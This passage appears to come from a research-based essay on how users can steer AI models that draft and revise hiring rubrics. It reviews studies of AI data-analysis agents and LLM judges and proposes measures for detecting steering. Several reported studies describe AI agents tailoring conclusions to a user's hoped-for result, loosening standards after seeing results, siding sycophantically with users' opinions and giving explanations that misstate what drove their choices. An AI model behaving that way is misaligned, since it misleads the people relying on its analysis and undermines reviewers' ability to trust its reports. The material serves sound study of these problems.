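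The agent's behavior at the end of the analysis fits the numbers better. Without the instruction, 10 of the 20 written conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, and with it only 2 did. In three runs the agent openly loosened its standard. In one of them it announced, after seeing the results, that 16 of 18 estimates pointing in the right direction was enough. So writing a rule down beforehand, as in preregistered scientific studies, helps only if somebody checks that the conclusion follows it.

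The instruction in this experiment was blatant. A user who hopes Ben will win is unlikely to type "choose the weights that make Ben win", though one who did might well get those weights. More commonly, a user reveals a preference without asking the model to act on it.

### When a stated belief is enough

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a weaker prompt, telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The prompt changed some of the agents' methods but not their average estimates. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 out of 20, and Codex's from 3 to 4. Differences this small could be chance, and 20 runs could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect.

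Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, in which four models produced almost 5,000 analyses. The questions were about red cards in football, programmers' speed with AI help, and television news and political views. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Others asked the model to look for supporting results, and the strongest of these encouraged it to keep trying analyses until it found some.

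The gap between the most sceptical prompt and the strongest request for support ranged from 34 to 66 percentage points across questions. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. This agrees with Alizadeh and colleagues' view that an instruction to search has a far larger effect than stating a belief.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) got a different result in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration, coffee, social media or gut bacteria, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular finding. On all four topics, the agents' reported results leaned towards the belief they had been given. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

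| Study | Effect of a belief alone | Effect of asking for supporting results |
|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | No clear effect on verdicts | Claude Code from 10% to 90% support; Codex from 15% to 25% |
| Bertran and colleagues | Modest | 34 to 66 points more support than with a sceptical prompt |
| Miao and colleagues | Results leaned towards the belief on all four topics | Not tested |

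The most likely reason for the difference is how the agents worked. In the study by Miao and colleagues, each agent tried ten analyses and used the results to decide on the next ten. After ten rounds, it chose one of the 100 analyses to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but the gap grew from round to round, and again when they chose what to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every analysis an agent had run, which would hide much of the effect of choosing one. The studies also used different models and worded the beliefs differently, so how the agents worked may not fully explain the difference.

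The agents' notes show how this could happen without any obvious misconduct. Two agents saw almost the same weak negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The one with anti-immigration beliefs took it as a finding. The one with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and decided to adjust for them. That adjustment is legitimate, but the problem is that only the second agent saw a need for it.

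A model's own expectations can have the same effect. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed medical data presented as being about either alcohol or vaccination. When the first adjusted result showed no harm, which fits what most people believe about vaccines but not about alcohol, three of the four agents did more follow-up work in the alcohol version. Similarly, people in the saliva experiment described earlier waited longer and retested after an unwelcome result.

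Of the three kinds of task described so far, the ten-round search is most like a chat about a rubric, because the user in such a chat also sees a result after every change. If the chat shows that the user prefers Ben, the model might look harder for problems with a rubric that ranks Ana first. This would be hard to detect in a single reply, just as the first round of analysis showed almost no gap.

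The finished analyses also looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of those by Miao and colleagues, and most of the human experts consulted passed 31 of 40 sampled analyses. These reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, not the search that led to it. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that could read the whole record. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest request for support, compared with 23% of those with a neutral prompt. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the difference between prompts but didn't eliminate it. A colleague who could read the hiring chat from the beginning would probably catch more steering than one who saw only the final rubric, but would still miss some.

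### Why a weight is harder to defend than a fact

A model pressed for a particular answer about traffic lights can keep referring to how the sensors work. The data analysts could similarly refer to their estimates, since an estimate near zero stays near zero whatever the user hopes for. Most of the shift in Claude Code's runs came after the estimates, when it had to interpret them.

The model has very little basis for defending a particular weight. It initially set the technical skill criterion at 0.5, but 0.45 would have been just as reasonable, so when the user asks for a little less, it has no fact to cite against the request. It may be right to agree, because the weights are supposed to express what the user and their organisation care about.

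Suppose the user asks five times to move 0.03 of weight from technical skill to communication, each time with a different reason, such as that clients call every day, that the last person in the job wrote badly, or that the team is losing accounts. Each change cuts Ana's margin over Ben by 0.27, so after four she still leads by 0.22. The fifth puts Ben ahead by 0.05, at weights of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 that would look sensible to anyone who hadn't seen the earlier ones. It would be odd for the model to refuse the fifth request after accepting four like it.

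A user can steer the rubric this way even if the model isn't sycophantic. Suppose there are five good reasons to give communication more weight and five equally good reasons to give technical skill more. A model that heard all ten and judged them correctly would leave the weights unchanged. This user mentions only the five that help Ben, so the rubric ends up favoring him even though the model judges each reason correctly. Training a model to resist pressure wouldn't solve this, because the model would have to think of the missing reasons itself.

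Some evidence suggests that models lean further towards the user when a question has no right answer. In the opinion test used by Yang and colleagues, the finished models sided with the user's stated views 92% to 94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The same models gave up correct answers under pressure in 43% to 68% of cases. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, and the models are small. But a preference about rubric weights is closer to an opinion than to a fact, so the opinion test may be more relevant here.

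Models held out better in the stereotype conversations than on plain facts, which at first seems like contrary evidence. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers specifically train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't train them to defend a correct fact against a stubborn user. If so, models should hold out least when a user wants to change a rubric weight, since no fact establishes that a weight should be 0.2 and no developer is likely to have trained a model to defend it.

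Other parts of a rubric are easier to check against facts. Ana's 4 for communication should be based on evidence in her application, so if the user wants it lowered, the model can ask what has changed. The job description may show how much of the work involves clients. If the model explained at the start that it gave technical skill a weight of 0.5 because most of the work is technical, it can point out that this reason still applies after the user mentions clients. A model that is good at defending facts should therefore resist changes to scores better than changes to weights. An experiment could test this by having the same simulated user argue for Ben by asking for changes to either the scores or the weights.

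## Whether a language model's scores follow the rubric

Once the user and the model have agreed on a change to the rubric, the model still has to apply it. If a spreadsheet multiplies the scores by the weights, a new weight changes the totals by a predictable amount. But if the user rewords a criterion or asks the model for a single overall mark, the result depends on how the model uses the new text. So the ranking may stay the same after the rubric is steered, or change even though the rubric hasn't.

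### Reversing a criterion

One way to test a judge is to reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They sampled 1,000 conversations with answers from two chatbots, Gemma and LLaMA. One small model, Mistral-7B, reversed the criteria, and another, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the same answers under both versions.

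When a criterion was replaced with its opposite, the judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's. It failed nearly all the other answers on both versions. Some of these double failures may be correct, because an answer that never mentions a drug's dose fails both a criterion that requires the right dose and one that requires a wrong dose. The low percentages may therefore understate how well the judge followed the criteria.

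A second test kept the criterion fixed and varied the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. Over 493 pairs, the judge passed the first and failed the second 37.7% of the time, and did the opposite 17.8% of the time. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce each result 25% of the time, so the judge did only slightly better than chance.

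Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's pass or fail verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the conversations or answers. They used about four fifths of some 43,000 criteria for training and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy, averaged across passes and fails, was 80% to 88%, depending on which chatbot had written the answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Failed criteria tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail".

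This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and it's often possible to tell which ones without reading the answers, as a teacher can with exam questions. The researchers ran the reversal tests partly to rule out this explanation.

The study's main limit is that it tested only one judge, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters, on reversals written by a similarly small model. The researchers checked the reversals by hand. They say the failures don't come from limited model capacity, but they didn't try a larger judge.

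### Stronger judges

Newer judges can follow an explicit rule almost perfectly. Pan and colleagues tested this with pairs of short answers scored pass or fail on five criteria. An answer won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to report that the rubric didn't determine a winner.

Six open models with no reasoning step named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of these conflicts, even though the researchers had given them the correct pass-or-fail results. In a similar test, three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, which had to read and score the answers itself, never broke the rule in 400 judgments of conflicting answers.

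When the researchers didn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases. In 119 of those, it didn't state what trade-off it had relied on. A user who asks for a verdict without weighting the criteria may therefore get one that depends on the model's own undisclosed weighting.

A model could follow the rule and still disagree with people. On ordinary chatbot answers where four people had all found the same conflict, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments under the explicit rule. It applied the rule correctly each time, but its scores differed from theirs.

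Features of a rubric that should make no difference can also affect the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, asked seven judges to score texts on a scale where 5 meant excellent, and again on one where 1 meant excellent, with the descriptions of each level unchanged. They also repeated the original scoring, since a judge's scores may vary even when nothing has changed.

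On a set of summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same score 86% of the time on a plain repeat and 82% after the renumbering. Gemma-4-31B fell from 98% to 81%, and GPT-4o mini from 90% to 65%. So a judge that reliably repeats its own scores may still depend more on the numbers than on what they stand for.

A rubric's level of detail can also affect scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether answers were accurate. Detailed prompts made the judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, though their accuracy rarely changed. Adding detail to a hiring rubric could therefore push a candidate below a pass mark even if nobody meant to raise the standard. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one criterion can also shift with the other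 criteria it considers alongside it. If the user adds knowledge of the sector as a criterion, Ana's score for communication might change.

Judges can also miss differences in the text they judge. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims slightly. The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that preserved the meaning, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that human readers agreed had made the claim go too far. They detected about 45% of stronger quantifiers, such as "all" for "most", and only 21% of removed hedges, such as "may". These were scientific claims, but a judge with the same weakness might give equal scores to an applicant who "led" a client project and one who "helped to lead" it.

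### Stated and applied weights

A criterion's stated weight is its number in the rubric. Its applied weight is how much the model's overall mark changes when an option does better or worse on that criterion. Researchers can estimate applied weights by varying one feature of an option at a time.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on invented profiles of freelance software developers. They combined 10,800 profiles with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to rate each candidate's chance of being hired on a 10-point scale. The prompt gave no weights. The table shows how much the score fell when a strong candidate lacked one thing.

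| Difference from the strong candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project required | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the freelance platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Preference for remote work when the project was on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

Adding up effects like these explained 90% of the variation in the scores. The model therefore scored much as if it were applying a set of weights, although nobody had given it any. Some of those weights reflected its own assumptions. For example, it gave lower scores to developers who charged less than the client had offered, and its explanations suggested that it treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience.

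The weights the model applied also changed with the context. The model penalised a lack of experience more when the client was a large firm. The penalty for having no reputation on the platform was about 6% larger for men with Arabic-sounding names than for men with European names, while the penalty for a lack of experience was about 3% smaller. Names made almost no difference to the average score, so comparing averages would not have revealed these differences. Technical skills and social background counted for more when the model ranked profiles side by side than when it scored them. A user who switches from scoring to ranking could therefore change the weights without knowing it.

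That study tested only one model, which is now old, and its prompt stated no weights, so it can't show how closely the model would have followed them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, came closer to testing this. They had four small models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products described by four features, and name the feature that mattered most. They then used each model's earlier choices to work out how much each feature influenced its decisions.

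The researchers' formula predicted 80% of new choices, but the feature a model named was the most influential one only 61% of the time. In many of the mismatches, two features had almost equal influence. The rest were at least partly real errors. In 314 mismatches the researchers examined more closely, removing the feature the formula picked changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the one the model named changed it 36% of the time. So if the hiring model's explanation cites communication as the deciding factor, that explanation may be wrong.

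A model's overall mark can also be inconsistent with its own scores on the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for several older judges that produced both, the criterion scores explained between 10% and 74% of the variation in the overall marks, depending on the judge. They would explain all of it if each overall mark were a fixed weighted sum of the criterion scores.

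Sometimes a model gives a criterion almost no weight in practice. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 models marked essays from the Thai bar exam for both their final answer and their legal reasoning. One weaker model gave high marks whenever the final answer was right, however poor the reasoning. Another marked essays down for leaving out the decisive citation, whether or not they reached the right answer.

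Suppose the hiring model gives overall marks, and those marks reflect only half of any change in the stated weights. When the user moves 0.1 of weight from technical skill to communication, Ana's lead falls from 1.3 to 0.85, rather than to 0.4. To bring Ben level, the user would need stated weights of about 0.21, 0.3 and 0.49. With a model that followed the rubric exactly, about 0.36, 0.3 and 0.34 would be enough. A model that responded only partly to the weights would hinder honest refinement as much as steering, but it would also make steering more visible, because the weights would look stranger to a colleague.

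Calculating the totals in a spreadsheet solves this problem, but a criterion's influence still depends on how much its scores vary. If the model gives every candidate a 6 or a 7 for communication, a weight of 0.5 on that criterion can separate two candidates by at most half a point. If its scores for technical skill range from 5 to 9, a weight of only 0.3 can separate two candidates by up to 1.2 points. Technical skill would then have more influence on who wins, despite its smaller weight.

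### Agreement with experts

A judge could respond to every change in a rubric and still give scores that an expert would reject. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared current judges with human labels on about 5,000 judgments from seven public benchmarks. The main judges were the inexpensive models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

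Language-model judges did fairly well on yes-or-no criteria. They agreed with the majority of human raters on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria, and with teaching assistants on 76% to 79% of criteria for chemistry answers. Graded scales were harder. On essays by language learners, the judges matched the human label exactly only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. On some other graded tasks, such as rating replies in a conversation, the best judges did about as well as people.

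On most of the graded tasks, the judges scored lower on average than people did. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) likewise found three earlier judges stricter than experts about whether a criterion had been met. If a model is equally strict with Ana and Ben, their ranking stays the same, but either could fall below a minimum score that they would have met if an expert had graded them.

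Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the judges agreed with one another more than with people on every graded task. More expensive models from the same companies repeated many of the same errors. So if a second chatbot also gives Ana a 4 for communication, that supports the score less than agreement from a person who knows the job would.

A judge that agrees with experts on one set of cases may not agree with them on others. Ding, Pang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) that rubric edits can pass validation and still shift a judge's preferences on other cases.

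### Testing criteria on examples

It is hard to tell what a rubric will reward just by reading it. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" replies. A judge using it may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30.

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples make it easier to choose between rubrics. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked two models which version was better. In one condition the models read the rubrics, and in the other they compared answers that another model had written to fit each rubric.

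| Source of the rubrics | DeepSeek V4 Flash, reading rubrics | DeepSeek V4 Flash, comparing answers | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reading rubrics | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72% correct | 84% | 36% | 77% |
| HealthBench | 40% | 91% | 15% | 76% |
| ResearchQA | 38% | 73% | 34% | 65% |

The models usually preferred the harmful version when they read the rubrics, perhaps because an extra criterion makes a rubric look more thorough. A user who asks a model whether a new criterion improves the rubric could easily get the same kind of approval.

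The method of Yang and colleagues also removes unnecessary criteria. It takes a strong answer that violates a criterion, edits it to comply, and checks whether the answer improved. In one of their examples, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. A second step doesn't improve a good one-step answer, so the method removes the criterion. Keeping such criteria can do harm. In another example, a wrong answer outscored the correct one, "Canberra", because it met two criteria about style.

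The user in the hiring example could apply this idea by writing two versions of an invented application that differ only in experience with clients, then asking which applicant the team would prefer and whether the model's scores reflect the difference. This would test the criterion without involving Ana or Ben. It wouldn't help the user choose between weights of 0.2 and 0.3, because *Rubrics on Trial* selects criteria and counts them equally. That method also uses a model to decide which answer is better, so the model's biases can still influence which criteria are kept.

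### Changing the scores under the same rubric

A user who can't justify a new weight can ask the model to look at the applications again. Suppose they argue that Ana's technical projects were easier than they seemed and Ben's were harder. A model that yields to pressure might lower Ana's score for technical skill from 9 to 7 and raise Ben's from 5 to 6. At the original weights, Ben now wins 6.6 to 6.4. The rubric hasn't changed, so a colleague who compared its first and last versions wouldn't see that the scores had.

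The user may not need an argument to change the result, because asking again may be enough. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges changed an average of 13.6% of their verdicts when they judged the same material again. If every new attempt had that chance of reversing the result, independently of the others, a user who asked five more times would see at least one reversal 52% of the time. The true chance would depend on the case, since some verdicts are much less stable than others. A user who asks for new scores until Ben leads is steering the conclusion without changing the rubric.

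The order of the applications can also help a user get the result they want. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models chose between pairs of résumés, and all of them picked the stronger one more often when it came second. With two of the models, the weaker résumé was more likely to win when it came second. A user who prefers Ben could happen to paste his application after Ana's and benefit, or could try both orders and keep the result that favors him.

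Steering the rubric can also leave the model's scores unchanged. If the user narrows "experience" to "experience with clients" and the model keeps its old scores for that criterion, Ana still wins at the revised weights, by 6.9 to 6.5. Someone who checked only whether the winner had changed would miss the narrower criterion, which would still be in the rubric and could decide the outcome later if a different model, or a person who read it more carefully, applied it to the same candidates.

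Anyone checking for steering therefore needs the scores from each stage as well as the versions of the rubric. Even then, the cause of a change may be unclear. When the model reworded the experience criterion in the original chat, Ana's score fell from 7 to 5. The new wording may have justified the drop, or the model may have lowered the score to match what the user wanted. Scoring the applications several times under each wording, in new chats without the user's remarks, would help distinguish these explanations. If Ana still gets about 7 under the old wording and 5 under the new one, the new wording probably caused the drop.

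## How to measure steering over a conversation

Anyone with every version of the rubric and the scores from each stage can calculate how far the criteria moved during a session and which candidate gained. A single transcript doesn't show whether the user would have made the same changes if those changes had helped a different candidate, because it records only what the user did with one favourite. Calculations from one session help a reviewer decide what to ask about, but measuring how often people steer requires comparing sessions.

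### A worked transcript

Suppose the user again begins by asking for communication to count for more because the job involves clients. This time they ask for a second change of weights instead of rewording the experience criterion, and the model takes a little weight from each of the other two criteria. The candidates' scores don't change, and Cal's total stays at 6.0.

| Version | Technical skill | Experience | Communication | Ana | Ben | Ben's margin over Ana |
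|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 7.40 | 6.10 | −1.30 |
| After the first request | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 | −0.40 |
| After the second request | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 6.50 | 6.85 | +0.35 |

The simplest measure of how far the weights moved is half the sum of their absolute changes. Halving avoids counting the same weight twice, once for the criterion that loses it and once for the criterion that gains it. Between the first and last sets of weights, the changes are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20, so 0.20 of the total weight moved, somewhat more than the 0.144 that would have been enough for a tie.

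Adding up the individual steps is also useful. Here each request moved 0.10, so the steps also add up to 0.20. If the user had raised communication to 0.40, disliked the result and gone back to 0.20, the first-to-last figure would be zero, but the steps would add up to 0.40. A large gap between the two figures suggests that the user was trying out weights, though they may only have been curious.

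Neither figure shows that the changes helped Ben, whose margin rose by 1.65 points. Moving 0.20 of weight from technical skill to communication would have raised it by 1.80, the most possible for a shift of that size, so these changes achieved 92% of the possible gain.

### Comparing the changes with the favourite's strengths

A reviewer could also check whether the weights moved towards the criteria on which Ben is strongest.

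| Criterion | Change in weight | Ben's score minus Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | −0.15 | −4 |
| Experience | −0.05 | −1 |
| Communication | +0.20 | +5 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. The weights look as if the user chose them to suit Ben's strengths.

But much of that correlation comes from the arithmetic. Multiplying each change in weight by Ben's advantage and adding the results gives 1.65, which is the change in his margin. Because the changes in weight always sum to zero, the correlation must be positive whenever the margin moves towards Ben. Any revision that raises communication and takes the weight from the other two criteria gives a correlation of at least 0.65. One honest remark from a user about client contact could easily produce a correlation above 0.9.

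A permutation test shows this weakness. It calculates how often a correlation this high would arise if the same changes had been assigned to the criteria in random order. Three changes can go in six orders, with correlations of 0.999, 0.82, 0.09, −0.45, −0.54 and −0.91. The order in the transcript gives the highest, so the p-value, the share of orders with a correlation at least as high, is 1/6, or about 0.17. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, which a session with three criteria can't reach even when the steering is blatant.

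With four criteria, the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, and with five it is 1/120. But even a tiny p-value would show only that the weights moved towards Ben's strengths, which would also happen if the user had learned that the job needs those strengths.

Uhlmann and Cohen used an earlier form of this measure in their research on hiring criteria. They correlated participants' ratings of the applicant's strength on each trait with their ratings of the trait's importance. A positive correlation for one participant would mean little, since a suitable applicant is strong on the traits that matter. The measure was informative because the researchers had randomly assigned applicants to participants and could compare groups. In a chat, researchers can also compare earlier weights with later ones.

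### Why edits are not coin tosses

Suppose a longer session contains five edits and all five help Ben. If each edit were an independent toss of a fair coin, this would happen with probability 1/2⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. Edits to a rubric don't behave like coin tosses, so this result isn't necessarily suspicious.

One good reason can justify several edits. If the job is mostly about clients, then communication should count for more, technical skill for less, and experience should mean experience with clients. The model might also spread a single change over five turns. When all five edits follow from one reason, the chance that they all help Ben is the chance that this reason helps him, which could be a half. Five edits in a row that help Ben would then be only about twice as likely from a user who always steers towards him as from an honest one, rather than the 32 times as likely they would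 be if the edits were independent.

A person's judgments also tend to shift together. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) measured this in the job-offer experiment described earlier by calculating Cronbach's alpha for students' choice of job and their ratings of its features. Alpha is near 0 when ratings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. It rose from −0.22 before the students saw the offers to 0.48 after they had chosen. Someone who warms to Ben may therefore revise several criteria in his favor at once, without deciding to change each one.

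The coin-toss comparison also assumes that an honest edit is equally likely to help or hurt the leader, which may not be true. A hasty first draft contains errors, and the candidate it ranks first is more likely than the others to have benefited from them, so honest corrections will hurt the leader more often than they help. If the reviewer didn't know in advance whom the user preferred, five edits in a row favoring Ana would have looked just as suspicious, which doubles the coin-toss probability from 1/32 to 1/16.

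A count of edits can also miss steering, because a user can steer by choosing when to stop. Suppose each edit is equally likely to move the margin one step towards Ben or one step towards Ana, and Ben starts half a step behind. A user who always makes five edits will finish with Ben ahead 50% of the time. A user who instead stops as soon as Ben leads, or after five edits if he never does, will finish with him ahead 11/16 of the time, or about 69%.

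A researcher could detect this steering over many sessions by comparing how often people stop just after their favourite takes the lead with how often they stop just after a rival does. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* similarly counted the extra follow-up work that agents did after unwelcome results. Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 1.1 further commands after its first sound analysis showed a harm from alcohol, and 4.5 after the same data showed the same harm from a vaccine.

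Records of what people look at could reveal one-sided searching before it leads to any edit. *Warning, Bias May Occur* (Wall, Blaha and colleagues, 2017) proposed ways to detect bias while people explore data on a screen. *Left, Right, and Gender* (2021) applies two of the resulting measures to people browsing a set of politicians. Each runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far someone's clicks depart from those expected if they paid everyone equal attention. One is based on which politicians they click on, and the other on whether those politicians are typical, for instance in their years of experience.

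In the hiring chat, a reviewer could count the user's questions about Ana's weaknesses and about Ben's. Unequal counts can be reasonable, because it's sensible to reread the leading candidate's application before hiring anyone. But the counts would at least help the reviewer spot a user who, as in the budget example, reread only Ana's application to look for a weakness.

### Separating new weights from new scores

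When the weights and the scores both change, a reviewer can split the movement in the margin between them. If d is Ben's score minus Ana's on a criterion and w is its weight, then, summing over all the criteria:

change in margin = Σ (w_new − w_old) × d_old + Σ w_new × (d_new − d_old)

The first sum is the effect of changing the weights while keeping the old scores, and the second is the effect of changing the scores under the new weights. Economists use the same idea, called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps.

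In the original chat, the new weights raised Ben's margin by 0.9. Rewording the experience criterion moved him from 1 point behind on it to 2 points ahead, which, at a weight of 0.3, added another 0.9. A colleague who compared only the weights would have missed half of the change.

The split between weights and scores can depend on which is counted first. If the user in the worked transcript had also reworded experience, with the same new scores, Ben's margin would have risen by 2.40. Counting the weights first attributes 1.65 of this to the weights and 0.75 to the scores. Counting the scores first attributes 1.50 to the weights and 0.90 to the scores. The results differ because the weight on experience changed along with its scores. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable compromise.

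A new criterion fits the same formula if it is treated as having a weight of 0 in the old version and someone scores every candidate on it. A minimum score doesn't fit, because it removes candidates instead of adding to their totals, so a reviewer has to work out the winner with and without the minimum.

### Changes in meaning and ordinary drift

New scores can come from a criterion that now means something else. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose a measure of this, which they call semantic drift. They had in mind the training of language models, where the wording of a criterion can stay fixed while the judge that applies it changes. The measure needs a fixed set of reference items, and the model scores them at the start and again later:

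drift = 1 − correlation between the later scores and the first scores

Suppose the company kept five old applications, and the model scores them under both versions of the experience criterion.

| Past applicant | "Experience" | "Experience with clients" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 6 | 7 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 |
| Fifth | 9 | 8 |

Shan and Shao suggest using a rank correlation, which is 0.5 for these scores, so the drift is also 0.5. The criterion now selects noticeably different people. Because none of these people is applying this time, neither Ana nor Ben can influence the result directly.

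Drift misses changes that leave the ranks the same. If the model lowers every score by 2 points, drift is zero, but somebody may now fall below a minimum. Drift also has no direction, so a value of 0.5 could reflect a change that helped Ben, hurt him or did neither. Because a model's scores vary from one attempt to the next, the reviewer should count only drift beyond that variation. Shan and Shao note that the measure's "empirical validation remains open".

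Other statistics for changing rubrics measure their quality, not whom they favour. *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) follows a rubric for chatbots through three rounds of automatic revision and tracks how widely the rubric separates the chatbots' average ratings, how much each chatbot's ratings vary, and whether their ranking stays stable. A steered rubric could do well on all of these, since a rubric changed to make Ben win can still produce a clear and stable ranking.

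People's scores drift too, even when they don't favor any result. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, usually some weeks apart. Each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas per round, plus one human-written idea that was repeated in the second round without warning. The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's rating would have to change by more than about 4.4 points to be convincing evidence that their opinion had changed.

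A single disputed score is weak evidence of steering. If the user first accepts a 4 for Ana's communication and later insists on a 3, ordinary inconsistency could explain the change.

The weights were steadier. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, contributed to the researchers' overall ratings, and found no significant change between rounds. That suggests people's priorities don't change much on their own, so a shift of 0.20 within an hour needs some explanation. But the estimates are averages over 63 people, who weren't choosing between the ideas and didn't see a running total.

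Rating the same idea in both rounds also corrected a false result. The software had used the first round's ratings to learn which ideas to pick, and the researchers rated its second batch 0.29 points higher. But their rating of the repeated idea rose by more than that, so the apparent improvement disappeared. A rubric session could include a similar control by having the model score one old application at every stage. If that application's communication score rises as much as Ben's, the model has become more lenient in general, not more favourable to Ben.

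### Comparisons that test the reason for a change

The quickest comparison is to score the candidates with both the first and last rubrics. Ana wins by 1.3 under the first and Ben by 0.35 under the last, so the verdict depends on the edits. The reviewer can then undo one edit at a time. Without the first edit, the final weights would be 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, and Ana would win by 0.55. Without the second, she would win by 0.40. Ben wins only with both edits, so a colleague should check the reasons for both.

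A second comparison applies the final rubric to new options. If the user's reasons were about the job, the new weights should also work for other candidates. If the company knows how past recruits performed, it can check whether the final rubric ranks them more accurately than the first draft does. There is no particular reason to expect a rubric fitted to Ben to pass this test, though it might if people like Ben tend to do well. Most employers have hired too few people for any one job to tell whether the final rubric is more accurate.

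Where there are no such records, the user can test the weights on applicants they don't know. Suppose one past applicant scored 4, 5 and 10 on the three criteria, and another scored 8, 7 and 4. The first draft puts the second applicant ahead by 6.90 to 5.50, and the final weights put the first ahead by 6.65 to 6.15. A user who believes in the final weights should accept the new ranking. If they object that the first applicant's 4 for technical skill is too low for this job, they have found a problem with the weights that was hard to see from Ben's application.

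Hiding the applicants' names tests whether the user's arguments persuade someone who has no favourite. A colleague who doesn't know the applicants could read the job description and those arguments, then choose the rubric's weights. For a fair test, the colleague should also read the arguments for technical skill, which the user had no motive to mention.

Swapping the candidates' strengths comes closer to the counterfactual definition of steering. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* shows how much a swap can reveal. The models could adjust for events that happened after exposure to alcohol or the vaccine, which was a mistake in every version. In data where the adjustment hid a real harm, GLM-5.2 based its answer on the adjustment in 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs. In data where the adjustment created a false harm, it did so in 0% of the vaccine runs and 20%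 of the alcohol runs.

GLM-5.2's choice depended on which conclusion the adjustment supported. If it had depended only on whether the data were about vaccines, GLM-5.2 would have favoured the adjustment for vaccines both times. Swapping Ana's and Ben's strengths would similarly show whether requests to change a rubric depend on the job or on which candidate is favoured.

Researchers can easily repeat a test with the candidates swapped, because a model can start a new chat with no memory of the first. They can also replay the whole session many times, first with a simulated user who wants Ben to win and then with one who wants Ana to win. If each user gets their favourite in 90 sessions out of 100, a win for Ben mostly reflects what the user wanted. These replays measure how easily the model can be steered, but not how often real users try to steer it, because the researcher has told the simulated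 users to try.

The same user can't repeat a session with a different favourite because they remember the first one, but they can state their weights again later. In *The Elasticity of Preferences*, Simon and Spiller (2016) had people make the same choice twice, six to eight weeks apart. Their preferences for the options' features shifted to support the first choice, returned to near their original levels, and then shifted again to support whichever option they picked the second time.

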